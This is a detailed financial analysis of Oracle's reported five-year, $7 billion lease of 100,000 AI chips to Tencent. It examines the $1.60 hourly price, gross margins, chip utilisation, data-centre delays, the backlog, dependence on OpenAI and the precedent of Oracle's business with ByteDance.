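The net figure of $18 billion is useful for judging how much Oracle has to raise from investors. But Oracle's operating cash flow already includes upfront payments, so subtracting the net figure from it would count the customers' money twice, once as cash coming in and again as a reduction in spending. Operating cash flow was $23 billion that quarter, so the result would be a surplus of $5 billion, when Oracle had a deficit of about $5 billion.

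Tencent's upfront payment partly fits this pattern. US rules prevented Chinese technology companies from buying the most advanced chips directly, as RYT9 notes, so Tencent could hardly have supplied its own, and paying in advance was the obvious alternative. But 30% upfront would not have been enough to keep Oracle from spending its own cash on new chips. Either Oracle already had the chips, the chips were cheap, suppliers' credit covered much of the rest, or the contract did not meet the standard Oracle was advertising to investors. The last is possible because Oracle said "most", not "all".

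The policy also makes the 30% weak evidence of desperation. Magouyrk said customers from start-ups to the most valuable investment-grade companies were accepting such terms. Oracle needed customers' cash, but it was apparently getting it from most of those who signed large contracts, so it had no obvious reason to give Tencent a special discount in return for it.

### Other explanations for the low price

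One possible explanation for the $1.60 price is that Oracle was short of money and sold its computing power cheaply. This would mean Oracle accepted less from Tencent than it could have got from another customer for the same chips, at the same time and on similar terms. There are at least four other explanations.

**The chips may have been old.** A five-year lease of H100s signed in 2026 would run until the model was almost nine years old, so a customer would expect to pay less, on average over the term, than the 2026 spot price. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports a median posted rent in November of $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, against $5.45 for the newest group. The match with the lease price is weaker evidence than it looks, because the older group also includes less powerful chips such as the A100. Dina's description of the chips as "advanced" does little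 to identify them, since journalists use the word for several generations.

**Tencent may have received a bulk discount.** Sun (2025), summarising a report by the technology news site The Information, writes that Oracle and other cloud companies had offered big discounts to win very large AI customers.

Oracle's contract with OpenAI, reportedly $30 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts, allows a rough check. In the summer of 2026 Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity containing more than 300,000 chips, or about 2.8 kilowatts for each chip. If OpenAI's capacity has the same mix, 4.5 gigawatts will hold about 1.6 million chips:

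$30 billion ÷ 1.6 million chips ÷ 8,760 hours = about $2.15 per chip-hour

This estimate is crude because newer chips draw more power, so OpenAI may get fewer of them and pay more for each. Still, it suggests that Oracle was willing to rent out modern chips in bulk at around $2 in 2025, when it was under much less financial strain. Tencent's $1.60 is about a quarter lower, a far smaller gap than most of those in the table of market rents.

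A large order does not guarantee a low price, however. Backlist's *What a 110k-GPU cloud deal implies about GB200 lease rates* cites a 2026 agreement for 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. The hourly price would be about half that if the count treated each GB200, which has two GPUs, as one. The deal was slightly larger than Tencent's and several times as expensive per chip. This is weak evidence, because Backlist is a list of links and does not name the companies involved.

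**Oracle may have agreed the price before rents rose.** Oracle and Tencent had probably signed by the end of June. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending rose 176% in the second quarter, mainly because of advance payments for computing and data centres. Large contracts take time to negotiate, so the companies may have settled on a price in March or earlier.

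For a B200, $1.60 was 31% below the spot price in early March and 76% below the spot price six months later. A 31% discount would be unremarkable for a five-year commitment to 100,000 chips with 30% paid in advance. On this explanation, Oracle's price was not low for the time, but Oracle signed too early, as did every other supplier that fixed its prices that winter.

The estimate may be wrong, and small errors could account for most of the discount. If Oracle was phasing in the chips over a year and the true figures were 90,000 chips and $7.5 billion, the price would be $2.11, which is close to the estimate for OpenAI.

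The third explanation is probably the most important, and it combines well with a bulk discount. The dates support it, and it does not require Oracle to have treated Tencent differently from anyone else. It is also plausible that the chips were old, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Oracle's need for cash may have lowered the price. A company with less need for cash might have held out for another 20 or 30 cents an hour, and outsiders could not tell. But there is one reason to think Oracle had the better bargaining position: Tencent could not buy these chips itself, had fewer potential suppliers than an American company, and had been paying at least $3 an hour elsewhere. This makes a distress sale less likely, but it also makes the low price harder to explain if the chips were new.

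### Whether Oracle would have made a profit

Oracle could still make a good profit at a low price, but there were already doubts about how much it earned from renting out chips. In October 2025 The Information reported, based on internal Oracle documents, that the company's gross margin on rentals of Nvidia chips was 14% in the latest quarter, compared with about 70% for the company as a whole. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. In a second article on the figures, Sun (2025) adds that the average over the previous year was about 16%, and that the margin ranged from under 10% to slightly over 20%.

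According to Sun, Oracle lost nearly $100 million renting out Blackwell chips in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, while older chips helped its margins. It also lost considerable sums on some smaller rentals of both new and old chips.

Oracle said the business would earn much more than this. It told investors to expect a gross margin of 30% to 40% on AI infrastructure, and in September 2026 Magouyrk told analysts that the guidance still held. He said components were getting more expensive but Oracle was charging customers more to make up for it.

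Both sets of figures can be right, because a company pays for a new data centre before customers start using it, so its margin is lowest while it is expanding fastest. Maxson said this was one reason Oracle's overall gross margin fell in the summer of 2026, and she expected the margin to level off over the next couple of years as the expansion finished. However, Oracle reportedly earned the 14%, while the 30% to 40% is at least partly a forecast.

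The example below tests the lease on one chip over five years, with equipment costing either the $50,000 implied by Oracle's GB200 order or an assumed $30,000 for an older chip. It also assumes that electricity, the building, maintenance and staff cost $4,000 per chip each year. Oracle does not publish that figure, and every $1,000 added to it lowers the margin by about 7 percentage points.

| Per chip, over five years | Older chip | New chip |
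|---|---|---|
| Rent from Tencent | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Chip and share of server | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Electricity, building, maintenance and staff | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Gross profit | $20,000 | $0 |
| Gross margin | 29% | 0% |
| Gross margin if the chip lasts six years | 36% | 12% |

The last row spreads the chip's cost over six years and charges only five of them to Tencent. Accountants disagree about how long AI chips last, and so do investors. 정 notes that the short seller Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that chips keep their value for too long. Rising H100 rents in 2026 were evidence against his claim, and Oracle reported renewing contracts for old chips at higher prices.

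The lease would have met or come close to Oracle's target if the chips were older. New chips would have earned roughly what The Information reported, but only if they were still useful after Tencent had finished with them. Oracle would have needed to charge about $2.00 to $2.35 an hour for a $50,000 chip with a six-year life to make a margin of 30% to 40%. The rough estimate for OpenAI falls within that range, but this may be luck because both calculations rely on many assumptions.

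The upfront payment helps Oracle most by reducing interest, which gross margin leaves out. Suppose Oracle borrows whatever Tencent's advance does not cover, at 5%, and uses all the money left after running costs to repay the debt. With an older chip, it borrows $9,000 and finishes repaying in the second year. Without the advance, it would borrow the full $30,000 and finish repaying in the fourth, so the payment also shortens the time Oracle's own money is at risk.

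For each new chip, Oracle borrows $29,000 and has only $5,800 a year to repay it. At the end of the lease it still owes about $5,000 per chip, or $500 million in total, which it has to earn from a later customer. Maxson told analysts in September that Oracle's projects start producing large amounts of free cash soon after they begin operating. A lease of new chips at $1.60, with much of the rent already spent, would have taken much longer to do that.

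## Whether Oracle had unused capacity to fill

Tencent's low price would make more sense if Oracle had been paying for data centres that nobody was using. But "unused capacity" could mean any of these:

- Oracle had installed chips that no customer was renting. Almost all of Tencent's rent would then have been extra cash.
- Oracle had leased buildings and secured electricity, but had not yet bought chips to put in them. Tencent's rent would have helped to pay for the space, though Oracle would still have had to spend billions on equipment.
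- Oracle wanted to build new sites and needed a customer's commitment before it could finance them.

Oracle's operating figures make it very unlikely that 100,000 chips were standing idle in the summer of 2026. They do not cover empty buildings.

### How many chips were idle

Magouyrk told analysts in September that Oracle's utilisation, the share of its AI chips in use or rented out, was 97.9% in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, according to Constellation Research. In a blog post in June, Oracle had given a worldwide figure of 97.5%. If 2.5% of its chips were idle, it would have needed an enormous number of chips in total to have 100,000 spare:

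100,000 ÷ 0.025 = 4 million chips

Oracle had far fewer than 100,000 idle chips. It delivered a little over 1.2 gigawatts of capacity in fiscal 2026, enough for about 430,000 chips at 2.8 kilowatts each, the average for its deliveries the following summer. Oracle also had chips from earlier years, but even if it had a million in total, only about 25,000 would have been idle.

Expiring contracts did not free up many chips either. Between March and May, contracts with 59 customers for 35,000 chips came up for renewal. Only about half of the customers renewed, but they kept 92% of the chips. Oracle sold most of the remaining 2,800 to other customers in the same quarter.

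In the summer quarter, Oracle renewed or resold all the expiring capacity, at prices 20% higher than in the previous contracts. Most of these chips were at least four years old. They were probably A100s or older models, because the H100 is too recent. Oracle has not disclosed the earlier prices, so the new ones may still be low. But Oracle was able to raise them, so it was not struggling to find customers for four-year-old chips. If Tencent was getting old chips, Oracle probably had other customers who wanted them.

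Oracle was also delivering new chips quickly. Between the end of May and 10 September, it delivered 850 megawatts of capacity with more than 300,000 chips. This was almost three times what it delivered in the spring quarter and 73% of the total for fiscal 2026, though somewhat below the nearly one gigawatt it had forecast in June. Oracle told investors that demand for its AI services was growing faster than supply. Any cloud company has an incentive to say this, but the renewals support the claim.

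About 131,000 of the new chips went to Abilene, Texas, Oracle's largest operating AI site. According to *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026), Magouyrk said that four other large US projects delivered nothing in the quarter. At least 169,000 chips must therefore have gone to smaller sites, in the United States or abroad. Tencent's order would fit within that number, but Oracle has not said where those chips are or who is renting them.

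### What the utilisation figures leave out

Neither the June post nor the September results define utilisation. Oracle discusses it alongside renewals and resales, so it probably means the share of chips that customers are renting, even if they aren't running anything on them. That definition is more useful for judging whether Oracle needed someone to lease its chips. But Oracle may leave out chips it is still installing, and there could be many of those in a quarter with 300,000 deliveries.

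The figures also have no regional breakdown, so a high worldwide average could hide many idle chips in Southeast Asia. Suppose Oracle had a million chips, 100,000 of them in the region, and that every idle chip was there. At 97.5% utilisation worldwide, 25,000 chips would be idle, a quarter of the region's total. That would be a serious local problem, but the idle chips would still cover only a quarter of the 100,000 that Tencent was renting.

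The timing is a bigger weakness, because Oracle may have signed the lease in the spring or even late winter, before the period that the 97.9% covers. If Tencent took over idle chips before Oracle calculated its June figure, Oracle would already have counted them as rented. With a million chips in total, renting 100,000 idle ones to Tencent would have raised utilisation from 87.5% to 97.5%. The high rate would then be a result of the lease and wouldn't show that Oracle could have managed without it.

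Oracle may have had 100,000 unused chips, but this is unlikely because rents for B200s more than doubled in about six weeks from early March. The chips would also have been worth $3 billion to $5 billion, at $30,000 to $50,000 each including their share of the servers, and Oracle would have been leaving them idle while asking investors for money to buy more.

### Delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin

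Oracle had empty buildings in 2026. The best-documented ones, at the $165 billion Project Jupiter campus in southern New Mexico, lacked electricity. The developers planned to generate it on site with fuel cells, which convert fuel to power without burning it. Stan (2026) reports in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that the gas pipeline had been delayed to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route.

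The project also needed an air-quality permit. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) gives the project's expected greenhouse gas emissions as 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's, and describes opposition from lawmakers and community groups. Officials planned a public hearing for 19 October. The developers had not begun building the power plant by then because they were waiting for the permit, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026).

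By the end of October, the timetable was in open dispute. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called it unrealistic and reported that neither the state's Environment Department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision about it. Days later, with the finished buildings still without power, the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the hearing. Gentin (2026) points out in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality permit* that this was the first time the developers had wanted more time.

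Oracle has said less about its site in Port Washington, Wisconsin. According to *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the September call by 龙, Magouyrk told analysts that construction there was going very well and that Oracle was working with the local power regulator on grid power. This suggests that Oracle had not yet settled how to power the site.

When an analyst asked about the delays, Magouyrk said neither site would affect Oracle's revenue or profit guidance for fiscal 2027. Neither had contributed to the 850 megawatts. He added that a large site opens in stages over many quarters, so a delay does not have a huge effect on any one quarter. He said it was a "bad plan" for a company to depend on every project finishing on time.

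His answer is believable for fiscal 2027. In June, Oracle expected to start handing over the New Mexico site in "1H27" and the Wisconsin site in "2H27", but didn't say whether it meant calendar or fiscal years. If it meant fiscal years, the New Mexico handover was due to start by the end of November 2026, which looks very unlikely because the buildings still had no power at the start of that month. If it meant calendar years, Oracle has until the end of June 2027. Either way, the early stages would have brought in only a small part of the New Mexico site's eventual revenue before fiscal 2027 ends in May. A long delay would do more damage in fiscal 2028.

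The delayed sites already had customers, so the delays do not explain the Tencent lease. Oracle dates the contracts for both sites to September 2025, and D'Ammassa links the New Mexico campus to OpenAI. Besides, Tencent was renting chips in Southeast Asia, and an unpowered building in New Mexico could not house them.

Oracle could in theory have sent equipment intended for New Mexico to Asia instead. There is no public evidence that it did, and the dates make it less likely. Stan reported the pipeline delay in August, after the lease had probably been signed, and Oracle had not planned to give customers any chips in New Mexico before June 2026.

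### Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia has its own supply of data centres and its own customers. Chinese companies rent there because they cannot buy the most advanced chips for use at home. According to ChinaTechNews, ByteDance and Alibaba also have large data-centre operations across the region, as Tencent does. American AI companies have less reason to put their biggest clusters so far away. Oracle could therefore have too little space in Texas and too much in Malaysia, or the other way round.

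Oracle had four public cloud regions in Southeast Asia by the time of the lease. A cloud region is one or more data centres that serve customers from a particular area. Oracle opened the first in Singapore in October 2021, according to an older version of the *Public Cloud Regions* list on its website, and a second there in June 2024 (Oracle, 2024). It added the Indonesian island of Batam on 15 May 2025 (*New Region in Batam, Indonesia*, 2025) and Kulai, in the Malaysian state of Johor, on 2 February 2026 (*New Region in Kulai, Malaysia*, 2026).

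The opening of the Kulai region is the most suggestive of these dates because it came only weeks or months before the lease. Oracle announced in October 2024 that it would invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia. If Tencent's chips were new and cost about $5 billion, they could have used up most of the planned investment.

But an opening date does not show how much space was available. When Oracle announced the Malaysian plan, it said it approached new regions by "starting with an optimal footprint and scaling as needed". A region may therefore open with few or no AI chips and grow as customers arrive. The later version of Oracle's list shows all four regions as live but gives no chip counts or megawatts for any of them.

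The best outside estimates date from a year before the lease. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes Singapore, Johor and Batam as together the world's second-largest hub for AI data centres. Oracle planned to lease buildings on Batam from the operator DayOne and was already its second-largest customer in that hub. ByteDance was by far DayOne's largest customer there, and was also believed to be using most of Oracle's own AI chips in Southeast Asia.

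Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected DayOne's customers to have committed to more than a gigawatt by mid-2026, with about half of it operating. If they were right, roughly 500 megawatts of space was on order but unfinished, some of it in Europe. Oracle's share was probably well under half, because ByteDance had ordered much more. Tencent's 100,000 chips would have needed about 280 megawatts at 2.8 kilowatts each, or perhaps half that if they were older chips. DayOne's unfinished buildings could have supplied some of this but probably not all, at least if the chips were new.

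DayOne could also build quickly, having taken one site of nearly 100 megawatts from nothing to full operation in less than a year. Oracle could have signed Tencent first and ordered much of the space afterwards, so a large lease in the region does not prove that Oracle had empty buildings there.

Under the reported terms, Tencent's chips were to be spread across several data centres, which is weak evidence that Oracle was using whatever space it had. Companies that train large models usually prefer to keep their chips together so that the chips can exchange data quickly. But Tencent also planned to use the chips for running models, which is easier to spread across sites, and Oracle may have been unable to find enough power in one place.

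### Existing space compared with a new site

Oracle has good reason to worry about empty data centres because its building leases last much longer than its customers' contracts. Safra Catz, then its chief executive, told analysts in 2025 that Oracle owned the equipment in its data centres but not the buildings, according to CRN Asia's *Oracle Q1 earnings*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that Oracle's leases on new buildings typically ran for ten years or more, and that 15-year terms created "a material risk of stranded expense". Smaller specialist cloud companies usually rented out chips for two or three years, and for five at most. To cover a 15-year lease, Oracle would need three successive customers with contracts as long as Tencent's.

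The same researchers estimate that leasing 2 gigawatts costs about $3 billion a year, or $1.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, the building space for one new chip costs $4,200 a year. This is more than the $4,000 allowed for all running costs in the earlier profit example, so that example may have overstated the profit from new chips.

The table compares the lease if Oracle rents a building specially for Tencent with the same lease if Oracle uses a building it would be paying for anyway. The figures are based on an assumed price of $50,000 for a chip that is worth nothing after five years, plus $2,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and staff.

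| Per new chip, over five years | Space rented for Tencent | Space Oracle already pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from Tencent | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Chip and share of server | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Electricity, maintenance and staff | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Additional rent for the building | $21,000 | $0 |
| Gain or loss from taking Tencent | −$11,000 | +$10,000 |

For 100,000 chips, Oracle would lose about $1.1 billion in the first case. In the second case, it would be $1 billion better off than if it had left the space empty. Both results depend heavily on the assumptions. The leasing cost is based mainly on US buildings, and if leasing cost half as much, Oracle would roughly break even on a specially rented building. If the chips were useful for a sixth year, both results would improve by about $8,000 per chip.

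This counts against the idea that Oracle needed Tencent to finance a new site. Oracle was using customers' money to pay for equipment. In its June results, Oracle (2026) attributed most of the backlog it had added over two quarters to large AI contracts in which customers had prepaid for the chips or supplied them. The Next Web puts the prepaid and customer-supplied parts of such contracts at $75 billion. Tencent's $2.1 billion would have covered about a third of the Malaysian investment. But if Oracle was building a site for Tencent, it had good reason to charge enough to cover the whole cost, and $1.60 probably did not cover the cost of new chips. Nobody has identified a site in Southeast Asia that depended on Tencent's commitment, and Oracle had announced its Malaysian investment well over a year before the lease.

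Space that Oracle had already committed to is therefore the most plausible of the three kinds of unused capacity. It is consistent with the recent opening in Kulai and with high utilisation, because a building without chips does not affect that figure. The evidence is still circumstantial. Oracle's accounts show that the value of its operating leases rose from $29.7 billion to $34.0 billion over the summer, but they do not separate full buildings from empty ones, or Asian from American.

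Empty space would explain only why Oracle preferred Tencent at $1.60 to no customer. Oracle could have rented the same chips in the same building to someone else for more, unless it had agreed on the price before rents rose in the spring or few other companies wanted that many chips in Southeast Asia.

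## The lease within Oracle's backlog and revenue targets

Oracle has told investors that its revenue will more than triple between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2030. Tencent's $1.4 billion a year would have counted towards that target, so Oracle might have wanted the lease simply to increase its revenue. But the contract was worth only about 1% of Oracle's backlog, and Oracle was on course to meet its near-term forecasts without it.

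### Oracle's revenue plan

Oracle's cloud infrastructure business brought in $7.4 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, 121% more than a year earlier. Total revenue rose 30% to $19.3 billion. According to 龙, Maxson told analysts that this was the first time Oracle's revenue had risen from a fourth quarter to the next first quarter. The fourth quarter is usually Oracle's strongest, so the rise suggests that new data centres were starting to earn money.

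Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027, about a third more than the year before. It first forecast $90 billion in March and added only "at least" in September. To reach $90 billion, it needs an average of $23.6 billion a quarter over the remaining three quarters, 22% more than in the summer quarter.

The long-term target is much higher. At its investor day in October 2026, Oracle (2026) forecast revenue of more than $225 billion for fiscal 2030, which it described as growth of over 35% a year. A year earlier, *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) put the growth rate at 31%. The target was $225 billion both times, but the required growth rate rose because fiscal 2026 revenue grew by only about 17%.

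Most of the growth has to come from cloud infrastructure. Nellis and Varghese (2025), in *Oracle expects cloud sales of $166 billion by 2030 as business expands*, reported that this business would make up nearly 75% of sales by then. Oracle (2025) published two versions of the plan within about five weeks (in billions of dollars):

| Fiscal year | September 2025 plan | October 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
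| 2026 | 18 | 18 |
| 2027 | 32 | 34 |
| 2028 | 73 | 77 |
| 2029 | 114 | 129 |
| 2030 | 144 | 166 |

Oracle is so far keeping up with its revenue plan. The annual report implies that cloud infrastructure revenue was about $18 billion in fiscal 2026, as planned. Quarterly revenue then rose by $1.6 billion between the spring and the summer. If it keeps rising by that much each quarter, the total for fiscal 2027 will be about $39 billion, well above the plan.

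### How much of the plan Oracle has already sold

Oracle's backlog was $664 billion at the end of August, and Maxson expected about half of it to become revenue within 36 months. Oracle expected only about 13%, or roughly $86 billion, in the first twelve months, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026). That would leave an average of about $123 billion for each of the next two years.

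The annual report gives a fuller timetable for the $638 billion that Oracle had under contract at the end of May:

| Period | Share of backlog | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 | 12% | $77 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 and 2029 | 34% | $108 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and 2031 | 34% | $108 billion |
| Later | 20% | not given |

Oracle had therefore signed contracts for about 85% of its fiscal 2027 revenue before the year began. The lease may be part of that 85%, but Oracle could easily have met its guidance without it.

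If Oracle recognises equal amounts of revenue from its existing contracts in fiscal 2030 and 2031, they will bring in about $108 billion each year. Even if all of that came from cloud infrastructure, Oracle would be $58 billion short of the $166 billion in cloud infrastructure revenue it plans for fiscal 2030. Some of the contract revenue will come from software and other services, so the gap is larger. Renewals will fill part of the gap, but Oracle also needs new customers.

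In October 2025, Oracle (2025) cited its growing backlog as the reason for raising its long-term outlook. The backlog then grew by about $200 billion in a year, but the 2030 target did not change. Oracle had probably set the target before it had all the customers it needed to meet it, and has been adding them since, which may explain why the target did not rise with the backlog. A five-year lease starting in 2026 or 2027 would have helped Oracle meet the target because it would have covered all of fiscal 2030.

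It would not have helped much, however. Oracle would need 41 leases of this size to close a $58 billion gap.

| Measure of Oracle's size | Oracle ($ billion) | Tencent lease ($ billion) | Lease as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised cloud infrastructure revenue, summer 2026 | 29.6 | 1.4 | 4.7% |
| Revenue guidance for fiscal 2027 | 90 | 1.4 | 1.6% |
| Planned cloud infrastructure revenue, fiscal 2030 | 166 | 1.4 | 0.8% |
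| Revenue target for fiscal 2030 | 225 | 1.4 | 0.6% |
| Backlog, August 2026 | 664 | 7.0 | 1.1% |

In its busiest 30 days of autumn 2025, Oracle signed $65 billion of cloud infrastructure contracts. That averages to the value of the Tencent lease about every three days.

### When the lease would have counted

A contract enters Oracle's backlog when the customer makes a firm commitment. Tencent's upfront payment would have stayed in the backlog as deferred revenue, which is money collected but not yet earned, until Oracle delivered the service.

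Oracle's backlog leaves out some payments that vary with how much the customer uses, so the full $7 billion is certain to have counted only if Tencent had to pay it regardless of use. Press accounts don't make clear whether it did. EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) calls the lease "proposed" and describes access to "as many as" 100,000 chips. If Tencent had an option on some of the chips, its firm commitment was smaller. If the deal was only a proposal, none of it was in the backlog. But earlier reports said the companies had signed, so "proposed" may just be loose wording.

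Oracle would have recorded revenue only once Tencent's service began. If service had started on 1 June 2026, the full $1.4 billion would have fallen in fiscal 2027. A 1 December start would have halved that amount, and a start after May 2027 would have brought in nothing before fiscal 2028. Installing the chips in stages would have delayed the revenue further.

The actual revenue might have been slightly more than $1.4 billion a year. When a customer pays more than a year ahead, Oracle treats the money partly as a loan, recording interest as an expense and adding the same amount to revenue. At 5% interest, Tencent's $2.1 billion would have added about $280 million to revenue over the five years and nothing to profit.

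The start date matters because most of Oracle's new AI contracts take a long time to produce revenue. Maxson said the contracts Oracle added to its backlog in the summer would bring in no revenue before fiscal 2028. According to Mark, the $300 billion contract with OpenAI starts in 2027. If Oracle could have leased Tencent some chips that were already running, it would have earned revenue within weeks, which might have made the lease more attractive than its size suggests. But Oracle had rented out nearly all of its chips by the summer, so it probably had few to offer at short notice.

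Maxson's remark also suggests that the lease's start date depends on when Oracle signed it. Oracle (2026) reported that its backlog grew by $85 billion between March and May. If Oracle signed Tencent in that period, the lease made up about 8% of the increase and could have started at any time. If it signed in June, the lease was part of the summer's additions to the backlog and probably would not have started until June 2027 or later, too late to add to fiscal 2027 revenue.

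### Dependence on OpenAI

Tencent might have been worth more to Oracle than its share of revenue implies, because it would have made Oracle slightly less dependent on OpenAI.

*Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) reports that when S&P downgraded Oracle in July, it estimated that OpenAI accounted for around half of the $638 billion backlog and called the relationship a key credit risk. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a highly critical analysis of Oracle's debt, gives the latest estimate, about 45% of $664 billion. Dividing the reported $300 billion contract by each backlog figure gives similar shares.

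The same calculation gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's share over time. It assumes that the full contract was in the backlog from August 2025 and does not subtract any revenue Oracle has already recognised from the contract.

| Date | Backlog ($ billion) | OpenAI's approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 455 | 66% |
| November 2025 | 523 | 57% |
| February 2026 | 553 | 54% |
| May 2026 | 638 | 47% |
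| August 2026 | 664 | 45% |

OpenAI's share has fallen considerably, but some of the growth came from other very large customers. Oracle attributed the jump in its backlog to $455 billion to four contracts with three customers. In December 2025 it named Meta and Nvidia among the companies behind the next $68 billion. There are no good public figures for each company's share.

S&P worries that Oracle would be left with data centres it could not fill if OpenAI got into trouble. 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* reports that the agency contrasts Oracle with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could use spare capacity for their own businesses and have more money in reserve.

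OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in October, according to Mark. If it pays Oracle the $30 billion a year reported in 2025, that would equal 60% of its revenue at the October rate, and OpenAI would have to grow quickly to afford it.

Some investors think the rating agencies have been too generous. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, reported that bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argued that S&P's figures did not justify even the lower rating. Dubitsky thinks Oracle's ratings are six notches too high and that OpenAI is "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating" to get data centres it would struggle to finance by itself.

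Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, is more optimistic about the backlog and considers its conversion into sales the strongest part of Oracle's plan. Ehsan worries more about Oracle's use of customers' money and equipment, which makes the company more dependent on a few large AI buyers.

The Tencent lease could have reduced Oracle's dependence on OpenAI only slightly. If OpenAI accounts for $300 billion of the August backlog, its share is 45.2% with the lease and 45.7% without it. To bring that share down to 40%, Oracle would need another $86 billion of contracts from other customers, about twelve times the value of the Tencent lease. If Oracle lost OpenAI's payments of $30 billion a year, Tencent's rent would replace less than 5% of them.

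Tencent was also a risky customer. Oracle's annual report, published around the time of the lease or shortly afterwards, warns that export controls and sanctions could stop it from serving customers because of where they are based or who owns them. OpenAI might run out of money, but the US government was unlikely to object to Oracle having it as a customer. Because the two risks are different, having both customers spreads Oracle's risk somewhat. But a company that mainly wanted to depend less on OpenAI would have had easier choices than a Chinese technology group.

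Diversification is a more plausible reason for the lease if Oracle saw it as a first step toward more business with Tencent. Tencent was spending heavily on computing in 2026, and a successful first contract could have led to bigger ones. There is no evidence that the companies discussed later contracts.

### How Oracle's shares reacted

Oracle's shares barely moved on Thursday 1 October after the Financial Times revealed the lease, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 AI chips from Oracle in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). They had fallen 29.5% since the start of the year.

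The profit at stake was small. At a 30% gross margin, the bottom of Oracle's target range for AI infrastructure, the lease would have produced $2.1 billion over five years, before tax and other expenses. Oracle had about 2.9 billion shares in June and sold more over the summer, so this comes to roughly 70 cents a share. That is about half a percent of the shares' $144.54 closing price later that month, well within their normal daily movement.

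Oracle may also have already included the lease in its backlog figures for May or August, in which case investors knew about the revenue and learned only the customer's name. Or they may have liked the revenue about as much as they disliked the political risk. One quiet day of trading is not enough evidence to tell which of these explanations is right.

The shares did respond to other news about Oracle's growth and finances. They rose by almost 8% in late trading after the September results, but soon lost about half of that gain. They also jumped on 28 October, when Oracle kept its 2030 revenue target the same but announced its fundraising limit and cash-flow target. By the autumn, investors seem to have worried more about how Oracle would pay to serve its customers than about whether it could find them.

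### Whether revenue growth could explain the deal

Revenue growth could be enough to explain why Oracle wanted Tencent's business, since its cloud division rents out chips. The lease is small compared with Oracle's $664 billion backlog, but so is nearly every contract, and a sales team would not turn down $1.4 billion a year for being a small part of the company's $225 billion revenue target.

Oracle was short of capacity, though, so its desire for growth explains the lease only if the space or chips would otherwise have earned less. That would be true if Oracle had spare buildings in Southeast Asia or had agreed on the price before rents rose. If neither was the case, wanting more revenue would have been a reason to choose a different customer.

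## How the lease compares with Oracle's business with ByteDance

When Oracle signed the Tencent lease, it already had a large Chinese customer in ByteDance, the creator of the video app TikTok. ByteDance had used Oracle's cloud for years, and by 2025 analysts believed it rented more AI chips from Oracle than any other customer. The Tencent lease therefore looks like an extension of Oracle's existing business. Oracle could also have wanted Tencent's cash, and too little is known about ByteDance's contracts to rule that out.

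### Hosting TikTok

The best-documented part of Oracle's business with ByteDance is storing and processing TikTok's US user data. *Creators aren't the only ones to lose out from potential TikTok ban* (Ford, 2024) quotes a June 2024 regulatory filing in which Oracle warned investors that a new law could make this work illegal. Losing TikTok would reduce Oracle's revenue and profit unless it could quickly find another use for the capacity TikTok uses.

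Oracle did not say how much TikTok paid. Kirk Materne, an analyst at Evercore ISI, estimated $480 million to $800 million a year, or 7% to 12% of the $6.9 billion that Oracle's cloud infrastructure business earned in fiscal 2024. Tencent's $1.4 billion would have been less than 5% of the same business by the summer of 2026. Efrati had earlier reported in *With TikTok Deal, Oracle Could Gain Billion-Dollar Cloud Customer* that TikTok could pay more than $1 billion a year, based on undisclosed data.

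TikTok is only a partial precedent for the Tencent lease. Oracle's job at TikTok was to keep American data away from the app's Chinese parent, while Tencent would have used Oracle's chips to build its own AI models. Hosting the American app is also no longer simply work for a Chinese company. By 2026 a joint venture, TikTok USDS, had taken over the app's US operations with Oracle as its "Trusted Security Partner", according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Letter to Oracle on TikTok USDS*.

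Oracle's silence about Tencent has precedent. Ford notes that the company declined to discuss TikTok in 2020 and, as late as 2024, left the app off its list of flagship customers. It later became more open, and CRN Asia's *Tik Tok and OpenAI confident of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure capabilities* describes TikTok's appearance as a customer at Oracle's 2025 conference. Oracle has been less open about the AI chips it rents to ByteDance.

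### Renting AI chips to ByteDance

The chip rentals are much more like the Tencent lease, but the evidence for them is weaker. The Information reported, citing two unnamed people, that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle. US rules allowed this as long as the chips stayed in the United States. Another unnamed source in the article said Tencent and Alibaba had talked to Nvidia about getting such chips for US data centres of their own. So Tencent had been looking for chips abroad for some time before it signed with Oracle.

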